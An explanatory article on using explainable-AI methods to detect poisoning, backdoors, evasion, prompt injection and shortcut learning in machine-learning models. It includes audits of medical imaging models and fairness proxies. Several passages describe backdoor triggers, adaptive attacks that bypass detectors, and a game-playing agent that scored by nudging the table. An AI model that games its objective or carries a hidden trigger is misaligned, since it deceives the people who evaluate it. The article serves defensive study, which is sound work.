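# Using explainable AI to detect attacks on machine-learning systems and to monitor them from development to deployment

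## What explanation methods compute and what attacks do to models

Explainable AI (XAI) is a group of methods for finding out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. An explanation can refer to parts of the input (such as the pixels or words that mattered), the data the model learned from, concepts a person would recognise, or components inside the model. Most of these methods were first developed to help people who have to check or justify a model's decisions, for instance in medicine or lending. Security researchers now also use them to detect faults in a model, whether an attacker or the training data caused them.

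The people who run a model mostly watch its accuracy and its outputs, but an attack or a bias can leave both looking normal while changing the reasons for an output. For example, a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative may learn to treat an actor's name as a sign of a good review if reviewers tend to praise that actor. It will still pass any test that uses reviews from the same pool. Similarly, a malware scanner with a hidden backdoor handles ordinary files correctly and misjudges only the files that carry the attacker's mark. A list of the features behind each output might reveal either problem, because the actor's name or a meaningless string of bytes would appear near the top.

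In *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019) applied this observation to manipulated inputs. They hypothesized that if an attacker alters an image so that a network misreads it, the explanation for the wrong answer should look anomalous. In one example, an attack made the network label a photograph of a car as a cat. The photograph still looked like the same car to a person, but the pattern of contributions inside the network combined parts typical of cars with parts typical of cats. The paper presents this interpretation as speculation, and the detector built on the idea needs its own evidence.

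An explanation can only be recognized as anomalous by comparing it with what is expected. Every security use of explanations therefore depends either on a person who knows the task and can judge that a feature should not affect the decision, or on a record of explanations for normal inputs that the operator compares with new ones.

### What goes in and what comes out

The most common kind of explanation is an attribution, a score for how much each input feature or internal unit contributed to one output. Gradient methods compute a score for each feature by measuring how steeply a trained network's output rises or falls as that feature of a given input changes. For an image, the scores form a heat map called a saliency map. Gradient methods are fast, but they require access to the network's weights, and a plain gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. DeepLIFT, a related method,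 compares the input with a neutral reference input and passes the difference in output back through the layers, so that the scores add up to that difference.

Perturbation methods hide or replace part of the input, run the model again and record how much the output changes. They do not require access to the model's internals, so someone who can only query the model can use them, but each explanation takes many queries.

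LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a more systematic version of the same idea. It makes many variants of one input by switching features on and off. In an image, it switches a patch off by replacing it with the average of the neighbouring pixels. It then runs the model on each variant and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME, DeepLIFT and four other methods all express an explanation as a base value plus one contribution per feature. They proposed SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) as the common standard for all methods of this form.

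Some methods return something other than feature scores. Anchors produces a rule, which is a set of conditions on the input that is enough to keep the prediction the same when the rest of the input changes. Concept-based methods start with examples an analyst has chosen to represent a concept, such as pictures with stripes. They find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates those examples from others, then measure how strongly the output depends on that direction. The result is a claim that a person can dispute, such as "stripes matter to the label zebra", but only for concepts the analyst thought of testing.

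Training-data attribution ranks the training examples by their influence on one of the model's outputs. Influence functions, the best-known technique, estimate without retraining the model how that output would change if the developer removed an example or gave it more weight.

Finally, some methods read a network's activations, the numbers that its internal units take while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect one property from those numbers, such as whether a language model is processing a harmful request. Other techniques break the activations down into a larger set of patterns, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Still others change selected activations to find which ones cause an output. Researchers usually call this work interpretability rather than explanation, but for security purposes it belongs with the other methods because it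 also yields a record of how the model arrived at an output.

*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes local explanations, which concern a single output, from global ones, which concern the model's overall behaviour. Analysts often build global explanations by combining local ones computed for a whole dataset. Checking a model before release may therefore require computing hundreds of thousands of explanations, while judging one suspicious input requires only one.

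### Shapley values and how SHAP estimates them

SHAP borrows from game theory the problem of dividing a joint payout fairly among players. The features are the players, and the payout is the model's output. A feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution over all orders in which one could add the features. Write $F$ for the set of all features, $S$ for a subset that leaves out feature $i$, and $f(S)$ for the model's output when it has only the features in $S$. Then

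$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the gain from adding feature $i$ to the subset, and the fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly that subset comes before $i$.

Suppose a model outputs 0.2 with no features, 0.6 with feature A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. The features can be added in two orders, and the Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over both. Adding A first raises the output from 0.2 to 0.6, a gain of 0.4. Adding it after B raises the output from 0.3 to 0.9, a gain of 0.6. A's Shapley value is therefore 0.5. B adds 0.1 when it comes first and 0.3 when it follows A, so its value is 0.2. The two values sum to 0.7, the full rise from 0.2 to 0.9. The features reinforce each other, since their separate gains total 0.5 and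 the remaining 0.2 appears only when both are present. Either order alone would unfairly credit that 0.2 to the feature added second, so the Shapley value splits it evenly.

Attribution scores might help a defender distinguish inputs that produce the same output. Another input could also reach 0.9 from the base of 0.2, but with 0.1 from A and 0.6 from B. A monitor that reads only outputs would treat the two inputs as identical, even though their attribution vectors are far apart. An attribution vector used as data for a detector is an explanation signature.

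Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive form with three properties. The scores and the base value must sum to the output (local accuracy). A missing feature must get a score of zero. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score must not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy or consistency because its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb.

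Applying the formula requires two compromises. The first is needed because most models cannot run with part of their input missing. SHAP therefore replaces $f(S)$ with the model's expected output given the features in $S$, which makes the base value the average prediction over some background data. Software often assumes that features are independent and fills the gaps with values from the background data, regardless of the known features. This can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a child with a thirty-year mortgage, and a dishonest model owner can exploit that. The scores also depend on the choice of background data, so anyone who compares explanations over time has to keep that choice fixed.

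The other compromise concerns computation time. The number of subsets doubles with each feature, so 15 features have 32,768 subsets and 30 have more than a billion. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that exact computation is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Garouani and colleagues cite work showing that this holds even for logistic regression, and report that common SHAP and LIME software scales poorly to large datasets. Kernel SHAP approximates the scores by sampling subsets and solving a weighted regression, with the heaviest weights on subsets that contain almost no features or almost all of them. Deep SHAP approximates them faster by using the layered structure of a neural network. A linear model with independent features needs no approximation, because each score is the feature's weight times its distance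 from the average.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

All the attribution methods above are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained. The explanation is separate from the model and may misdescribe it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computes. Garouani and colleagues summarise critics' objection that LIME and SHAP both approximate a model around a single input and can miss its underlying nature. They also point out that the field has no agreed measure for deciding which of two explanation methods is better.

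The alternative is a model that is interpretable by design. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself," which is hard to dispute for a short decision tree or a linear score with ten terms. Some larger models are designed to keep some of this interpretability. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts, then computes its answer only from those. A prototype network compares each input with typical cases it has learned for every class and bases its answer on the resemblance.

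A model designed to be readable can still be attacked. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) presents one such model, XSEC, and tests it against attacks that aim to change the prediction and attacks that aim to change the explanation while keeping the predicted label. The prediction attacks succeeded more often when the attacker could make larger alterations, much as they did against an older prototype network. Explanations that are part of the computation are an option when the defender can choose the model, but a defender who has bought a model, or needs the accuracy of a very large one, usually has to work with post hoc methods.

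### What attackers touch, and what an explanation could show

The usual reference for attacks on machine learning is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. NIST (2026) announced a draft of the next edition on 9 November 2026. The draft focuses on agentic systems, in which a model acts through software tools, and is open for comment until 18 December.

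Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples, while in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters. Some poisoning aims to ruin the model's performance overall, and ordinary accuracy tests usually catch that without explanations. Targeted poisoning is harder to find because it changes the output only for a few chosen inputs. In the clean-label variant, the attacker cannot alter the labels, so a person reading the data may find nothing wrong with the labels. Feature attributions for the inputs that weren't targeted will probably look normal too. Once someone has noticed a wrong output, training-data attribution has a better chance of finding the poison because it can trace that output to the examples responsible. Attackers can also use training-data attribution. Vassilev and colleagues describe work in which researchers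 designed the poison using influence functions, which are one such method.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The 2017 BadNets attack added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. An explanation of such an image should attribute the output largely to the patch. Explaining a clean image does not reveal the backdoor, because the backdoor plays no part in that output, so the defender needs a triggered input or a way to reconstruct the trigger. Newer triggers can be spread across the whole image or imitate natural reflections, which leaves no compact spot for a heat map to highlight.

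Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features unless the defender assumes something about the attack. An attribution can show that a model relies heavily on a pair of sunglasses, but not whether somebody planted that reliance or the model learned it from a pattern that happened to be in the training photographs. The difference may not matter much to a developer deciding whether to release the model, since both are defects, but it matters to an investigator looking for a culprit. Their taxonomy also covers theoretical backdoors that are provably undetectable, although whether anyone can build them in practice is still an open question.

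Evasion happens after deployment and doesn't change the model. The attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. In the notation of Fidel and colleagues, an input $x$ with correct class $c$ becomes $x + \delta$ such that $f(x+\delta) \neq c$, with the size of $\delta$ below a small limit $\epsilon$. A white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model, can calculate $\delta$ from gradients. A black-box attacker, who can only send queries, often succeeds with fewer than a thousand of them. Evasion is the most natural case for explanations, because something in the altered input must have led the model to its wrong answer.

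Real evasion attacks can be cruder than laboratory ones, though. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculating changes to them. An explanation method tuned on gradient-based attacks may not flag such inputs as unusual.

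Prompt injection is an attack on systems that use language models. These models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text meant as data can act as a command. In the direct form, the user types the hostile text, often as a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get around the model's restrictions. In the indirect form, a third party hides it in a web page, email or document that the model will read for someone else. Attribution could in principle trace a strange action to one planted sentence, but a high score for the retrieved text is weak evidence of an attack, because a good summary of a document also depends on its text. The sign of an attack is that the model processes the text as an instruction, and evidence of this is more likely to be found in the activations than in a ranking of input words.

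Extraction attacks steal information about a model or its training data. Model extraction recovers a model's parameters or architecture, or builds a working copy, from its answers to queries. Other attacks reconstruct training data or determine whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Explanations are little help in detecting these attacks, because each query can be an ordinary input that the model answers for ordinary reasons, and the attack shows only in the pattern of queries. A partial exception is a language model that repeats a memorised passage, where training-data attribution might identify the source. Publishing explanations can make extraction attacks easier, because explanations reveal information about the model. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, cites one method that copies a model using its gradient-based explanations,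 without any of the original data. Explanations are also unsuited to detecting attacks that only make a model slow or expensive to run, and a record of computing load works better for those.

### The stages of a model's life

The 2025 taxonomy divides predictive machine learning into training and deployment. It uses more stages for generative models, from data collection through evaluation to monitoring and further rounds of improvement. Five stages are enough to classify the uses of explanations.

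| Stage | What an attacker can reach | What explanations can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Training examples, labels, websites that feed a scraped dataset | Ranking examples by influence, to find the few that do unusual work |
| Training | Parameters, training code, ready-made models from suppliers | Clustering activations, to separate poisoned examples from clean ones |
| Pre-release testing | Usually nothing new, but earlier tampering is already in the model | Attributions and concept tests for shortcuts, biases and backdoors |
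| Deployment | Inputs, documents the model reads, queries | Explanation signatures for single inputs, probes on activations, tracking of attribution drift |
| Updating | Fresh data from users and the outside world | Comparing reasons before and after retraining, tracing a failure to its source |

A shortcut, in the third row, is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the real task, like the actor's name in the film reviews. Attribution drift occurs when a deployed model relies on different features over time. This can happen without an attacker, because real-world inputs also change.

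Updating has its own row because several of the documented poisoning attacks happened at that stage. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after less than a day on Twitter, where users had poisoned it through conversation. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the VirusTotal service so that it would misclassify the family. All three systems kept learning from new data after release, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that the attackers relied on this. Even a thorough check before release would have come before the attacks. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a more general result, a mathematical proof in the tradition of Gödel's incompleteness theorems that supports continuous monitoring and updating as the security model for AI.

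### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and its operator chooses a threshold above which the input counts as an attack. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so neither rate means much without the other.

Because attacks are rare in most systems, even a low false alarm rate can produce many false alarms for each real attack. Fidel and colleagues list several earlier detectors, including one that compares a model's outputs before and after simplifying the image. It detected 84.5% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 5%. Suppose a service receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. That detector would catch about 85 of them and raise some 50,000 false alarms, so an analyst would open nearly 600 alerts for each attack detected. Another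 detector on the list caught 99.1% of one type of attack at a false alarm rate of 0.2%, or about 21 alerts per attack detected. Against a different type, it caught 91.6% at a false alarm rate of 4.8%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the chance that the detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. If two attacks score 0.9 and 0.4 and three harmless inputs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the attack scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

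A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. For example, a detector that scores every attack above 95% of harmless inputs but below the remaining 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, yet it cannot catch any attack without also flagging 5% of harmless inputs. For a busy service, the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 0.1% or less is more informative, but papers often leave it out.

All these figures also depend on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack to evade it as well as to fool the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples, and another that broke thirteen defences with attacks tailored to each. A detection rate measured only against attackers unaware of the detector is best read as an upper limit.

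## Finding biases and shortcuts before release

A model that relies on a shortcut can pass an accuracy test, so a developer can use explanations before release to check whether the reasons behind its correct answers are acceptable. But nobody can look through a hundred thousand heat maps, and a small sample may miss the unusual ones.

### Clustering heat maps

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) proposed sorting the heat maps by machine first, a method they called spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Their main test case was PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They examined a deep neural network and an older type of model called a Fisher vector classifier. Both were very accurate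 on the test photographs, including those of horses.

SpRAy begins by computing one heat map per image with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP starts from the model's output score and passes it back towards the pixels. At each layer, every unit divides its share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

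Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to the activation of unit $j$. If a unit with relevance 0.6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units below it, those units receive relevance scores of 0.4 and 0.2. Each step preserves the total relevance, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

The software then shrinks all heat maps to the same small size to speed up the comparison, and applies spectral clustering, which groups similar heat maps. The clustering also produces a series of eigenvalues, numbers that describe how cleanly the collection splits. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates well-separated groups. Finally, an analyst looks at examples from each group and decides whether the strategy behind it is legitimate, because the software cannot distinguish a relevant feature, such as part of a horse, from an irrelevant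 one, such as a copyright line.

For the Fisher vector classifier, the horse images fell into four groups. The heat maps centred on the horse and rider in one group, on wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and on a source tag in a corner of the photograph in the other two, one of portrait and one of landscape images. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which was distinctive of that class, but researchers had used the dataset for almost a decade without noticing it. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the finding by editing images. Cutting the tag out of horse pictures greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" prediction but left the neural network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

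Individual heat maps had already revealed the tag in the horse example, so a second finding makes a better case that clustering is necessary. The neural network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others at the edges. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand and missed this, but SpRAy led them to it because the clusters for "aeroplane" were so distinct. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

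SpRAy probably works best for shortcuts that appear in a fixed position, such as a corner tag or a border, because it compares heat maps by position. The analyst still has to decide what counts as a fault. For example, heat maps of a network trained to play the video game Pinball showed that it ignored the flippers. It had learned to score without limit by nudging the table, which works in the game but would fail on a real machine because the machine would register a tilt.

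### A full case: COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several groups published neural networks that appeared to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models to investigate what they relied on. Developers had generally published instructions for building their networks rather than the trained networks themselves, and the same instructions can produce many different networks. The team therefore trained and audited hundreds of variants of a representative design, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

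Like the published models, the first set of rebuilt models learned from 408 X-rays for the positive cases, mostly cropped from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital for the negative ones. The models could therefore use any systematic difference between the two sources as a shortcut to tell positive from negative images. DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset, with all images from the Valencia region of Spain, and expected it to contain fewer shortcuts, but it had some of its own. According to their summary of the data, 58.1% of the Valencian positive images were taken from the front of the patient, compared with 4.7% of the negative ones.

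Models trained on the two datasets reached AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new X-rays from the same sources as their training data. DeGrave and colleagues found that these fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on X-rays from the other dataset. Guessing scores 0.5, so the first model lost about half of its advantage over guessing and the second about three fifths. Simpler models showed the same gap. The gap also remained when an outside X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, which rules out the explanation that the outside cases were merely harder to see.

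To find the cause of the drop, the team computed saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a gradient method that compares each image with many reference images, here COVID-negative ones. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that radiographers place on an image to mark left and right, arrows drawn on the published figures, the corners of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to assess COVID-19.

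A saliency map shows where a model is sensitive, but a reader has to guess which property of that region matters. DeGrave and colleagues therefore also trained two generative networks, one to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones and the other to do the reverse. Converting an image and then converting it back had to reproduce the original. The generators changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The classifiers reliably assigned the converted images to the opposite class, so the generators had evidently changed features that the classifiers use.

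The most direct evidence came from editing the images by hand. The team swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about a one-in-a-million chance to about even. Only about four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had a greater effect. In the positive image, the log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, a large drop that still left the model about 99% confident of COVID-19. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of another negative image also raised the odds several hundredfold, but the model still classified it as negative.

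The study gives a reason to doubt that testing at another hospital, the usual remedy for this sort of failure, is enough. Networks could predict both the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam well across the two datasets. If either is associated with COVID-19 in both places, using it as a shortcut will improve a model's result on the outside test too. From this and the performance lost on outside data, DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from signs of the disease.

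An earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech et al., 2018), showed how much a model can gain just from knowing which hospital system an X-ray came from. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems reached an AUROC of 0.931 on test images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital system's average pneumonia rate reached 0.861 on the two-system test set, though it would be useless within either system because every patient there would get the same score.

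A developer can also look for shortcuts in a dataset before training the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks, called detectives, that each respond to one kind of difference, such as image sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive from the negative images in a dataset, the dataset contains that shortcut. The detectives found both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, and neither in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. One of the three was BIMCV, from which DeGrave and colleagues took their Valencian positives. Their problem arose from combining those positives with negatives from elsewhere. Finding no sharpness or contrast shortcut also doesn't rule out shortcuts based on markers or patient position.

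### Searching a whole model for concepts

Heat maps are computed for particular images, so an analyst sees a shortcut only if some of those images contain it. Concept-based tools start from the model's internal units instead, but older ones examine only the concepts the analyst chooses. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that assigns a meaning to every unit in a layer and then reports which units fit the task.

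For each neuron, SemanticLens collects the images that activate it most strongly (30 are enough for a stable result) and crops them to the relevant part. It passes these crops to a second network of the CLIP type, which has learned from captioned pictures to place images and texts in a common space, so that a photograph of a palm tree lies close to the words "palm tree". SemanticLens then averages the positions of a neuron's crops to get that neuron's vector $\vartheta_k$. An analyst can type in a phrase and find the neurons whose vectors are closest to it. In a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of everyday photographs, a search for "person" found one neuron that responds to hijabs and another that responds to dark skin. A search for "watermark" found neurons that respond to text printed over an image.

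For an audit, the analyst writes one list of valid concepts for a class and another of spurious ones. Each neuron receives a score against both lists. The score for the spurious list is

$$a_k^{\text{spur}} = \max_{s}\,\bigl[\cos(\vartheta_s, \vartheta_k) - \cos(\vartheta_{\varnothing}, \vartheta_k)\bigr]$$

where $s$ runs over the spurious concepts, the cosine measures similarity of direction, and $\vartheta_{\varnothing}$ is the vector for an empty phrase. A score above zero means that the neuron resembles at least one spurious concept more than it resembles nothing in particular. A version of LRP then measures how much each neuron contributes to the class. Neurons that match neither list go to a person for inspection, which gives the method some chance of exposing a shortcut that nobody thought to list.

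Dreyer and colleagues demonstrated the audit on the ImageNet class "ox". The classifier correctly used neurons for curved horns and rough fur, but it also used neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, probably because the training photographs included farmers working with oxen. To test whether these spurious features affected the classifier's output, the researchers generated images that contained them but no ox. When each image contained one feature, the "ox" score separated these images from real ox pictures almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. When each image contained all three, the AUROC fell to 0.91, and "ox" was among the model's top five answers for more than half of the images. Spurious neurons that do little harm individually may therefore do harm in combination.

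The audit examined 26 more classes and found none in which all the relevant neurons matched valid concepts. The classifier used snow to recognize "shovel", a child to recognize "screwdriver" and a Black person to recognize "steel drum". However, the audit counts any background feature as invalid, and the ox test suggests that many such features would hardly change an answer on their own.

The same researchers audited a network that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. Neurons for reddish skin and blue plasters contributed strongly to the output "not melanoma", and neurons for rulers contributed slightly more to "melanoma". Removing the neurons for these artefacts, 40 of the 512 in the layer before the output, raised accuracy on clean melanoma images from 71.4% to 72.8%. The model remained sensitive to the artefacts, evidently because the remaining neurons carried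 much of the same information. A reddish tint still reduced its accuracy on images of harmless conditions by more than 20%. The model became much less sensitive only after the researchers retrained it with artefacts pasted at random onto the training images, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the diagnosis.

SemanticLens relies on the second network to label neurons, so it will presumably mislabel a neuron that responds to something that network cannot represent. For skin images, the researchers used a version of the second network trained on skin lesions. They also found some models much harder to audit than others. VGG-16, an older image classifier, has many neurons that each respond to several unrelated things and fit no list well.

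### Protected traits and their proxies

The "steel drum" result also concerns fairness, because skin colour affects an answer that has nothing to do with it. For models that use tabular data, such as those for lending or hiring, the usual check is more direct. If a protected trait such as sex or ethnicity is among the inputs, the auditor averages the size of its SHAP values over many people and sees how high it ranks. If the developer has removed the trait, the auditor looks for proxies, which are other inputs that carry the same information. One way is to train a second model to predict the trait from the remaining inputs, then check whether the inputs it relies on also rank high in the audited model.

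A low attribution score for the protected trait is easy to misread. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from group A, 80 of whom live in the north of the city, and 100 from group B, 20 of whom live there. The model gives each applicant a score of 0.30, plus 0.40 for living in the north and 0.01 for belonging to group A, and the lender approves everyone above 0.5. If the software treats the inputs as independent, each input's SHAP value is its weight times its difference from the average, and the results are as follows.

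| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants living in the north | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Average SHAP value of group membership | +0.005 | −0.005 |
| Average SHAP value of district | +0.12 | −0.12 |
| Applicants approved | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

For any single applicant, group membership contributes 0.005 either way and district contributes 0.20, forty times as much. An auditor who checked only the protected trait would find almost no effect, and removing the trait from the model would not change any decisions, but group A gets four times as many loans.

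The other way to compute SHAP values accounts for the link between group and district. It would give a northern applicant from group A a value of about 0.06 for group membership instead of 0.005. The value would still be about 0.06 if the lender deleted the group term from the model, because group membership helps predict where a person lives. A reviewer therefore cannot conclude from the larger value that the model uses group membership, or from the smaller one that the outcomes are fair.

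Outcome tests address that question by directly comparing results between groups. The simplest compares approval rates, here 80% and 20%. Another compares the treatment of people who deserved the same result. If half the applicants in each district would repay, both groups contain 50 reliable borrowers, but the lender approves 40 of them in group A and only 10 in group B. In that case, district does not even help predict repayment. If northerners did repay more often, the gap in approvals would remain, but the argument about it would be different, and attribution could not settle it.

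Attributions become useful once an outcome test has found a gap. Group A's average score is 0.25 higher than group B's. Because SHAP values add up to the output, the auditor can divide this difference among the inputs. In the table, 0.24 comes from district and 0.01 from group membership, so the lender knows that district is the input to justify or replace.

Proxies are harder to remove from images than from tables because there is no column to delete. A network could predict patients' sex from the chest X-rays studied by DeGrave and colleagues, even at hospitals outside its training data. Explanations can also vary in quality between groups. *A multi-institutional study using artificial intelligence to provide reliable and fair feedback* examined a system that grades surgeons' skill and found its explanations less reliable for some groups, such as surgeons operating on larger prostates.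 An auditor who relies on explanations might overlook faults more often in the groups the audit should protect.

### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

Published demonstrations tend to report shortcuts that someone found, so it is hard to tell from them how many went unnoticed. To measure this, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted their own shortcuts in training data (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

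To check that each model had learned its shortcut, they first added the feature to images that the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as faulty if at least 85% of these images switched to the class with the shortcut, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for every class and every planted feature. They then compared heat maps from faulty and clean models, using an index of visual similarity on which two random images score close to 0. They read 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

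Heat maps do reasonably well when the auditor knows which feature to look for and examines images that contain it. For the hospital tag in the bone-age task, three gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67 for similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A fourth, guided backpropagation, scored 0.81. But the heat maps of clean models, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it when it was present, scoring between 0.46 and 0.61 against the same ideal map. An auditor who sees a highlighted tag therefore cannot be sure that the model uses it. None of the methods was reliable for the blurred background.

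The harder test imitates an auditor who doesn't know about the shortcut and has only ordinary images without it. It compares the faulty model's heat maps with the clean model's. For guided backpropagation on bone age, the maps looked much the same, with a similarity of 0.75. For the other three methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods do not reveal the tag under these conditions. On their own scale, those three values count as weak similarity, so the maps did differ. However, a real auditor has no clean copy of the model to compare with, and a difference on images without a tag doesn't show that the model relies on one.

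Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits. Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but missed the blur even when they tested for it. The scores for ordinary medical concepts did not reveal a hidden fault. Ranking training examples by influence helped only when the researchers started from an image that contained the shortcut.

SpRAy's discovery of the aeroplane padding, which seems to contradict this, came under different conditions. Lapuschkin and colleagues had thousands of images, including those with the artefact, whereas Adebayo and colleagues' harder test removes the shortcut from the images being inspected. An auditor with a sample of the real training data is closer to Lapuschkin and colleagues' situation, and a customer testing a purchased model on their own images is closer to the harder test.

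*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of the conclusion. It proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective in that setting. This may well be right about the information that explanations contain, but a person might not notice that information. Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people do.

Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The median ratings for the faulty models were as follows:

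| What participants saw | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation moved the typical participant from approval to indecision, and none led to rejection. Only the concept scores led to rejection when participants were warned. That may be because participants could see the suspicious concept by name in the scores, but had to work out for themselves what a bright patch on a heat map meant.

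### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

The participants in that study had no special knowledge of dogs, and experts might do better. US Food and Drug Administration guidance partly relies on that assumption, since it asks developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for clinicians to review. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the assumption in a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states.

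Each participant read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and estimated how likely each of three causes was: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. After two cases without AI, participants saw six with a model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half the participants also saw heat maps. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that this model's heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

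| Condition | Change in diagnostic accuracy from the 73.0% baseline (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Accurate model, no heat maps | +2.9 |
| Accurate model, with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no heat maps | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heat maps | −9.1 |

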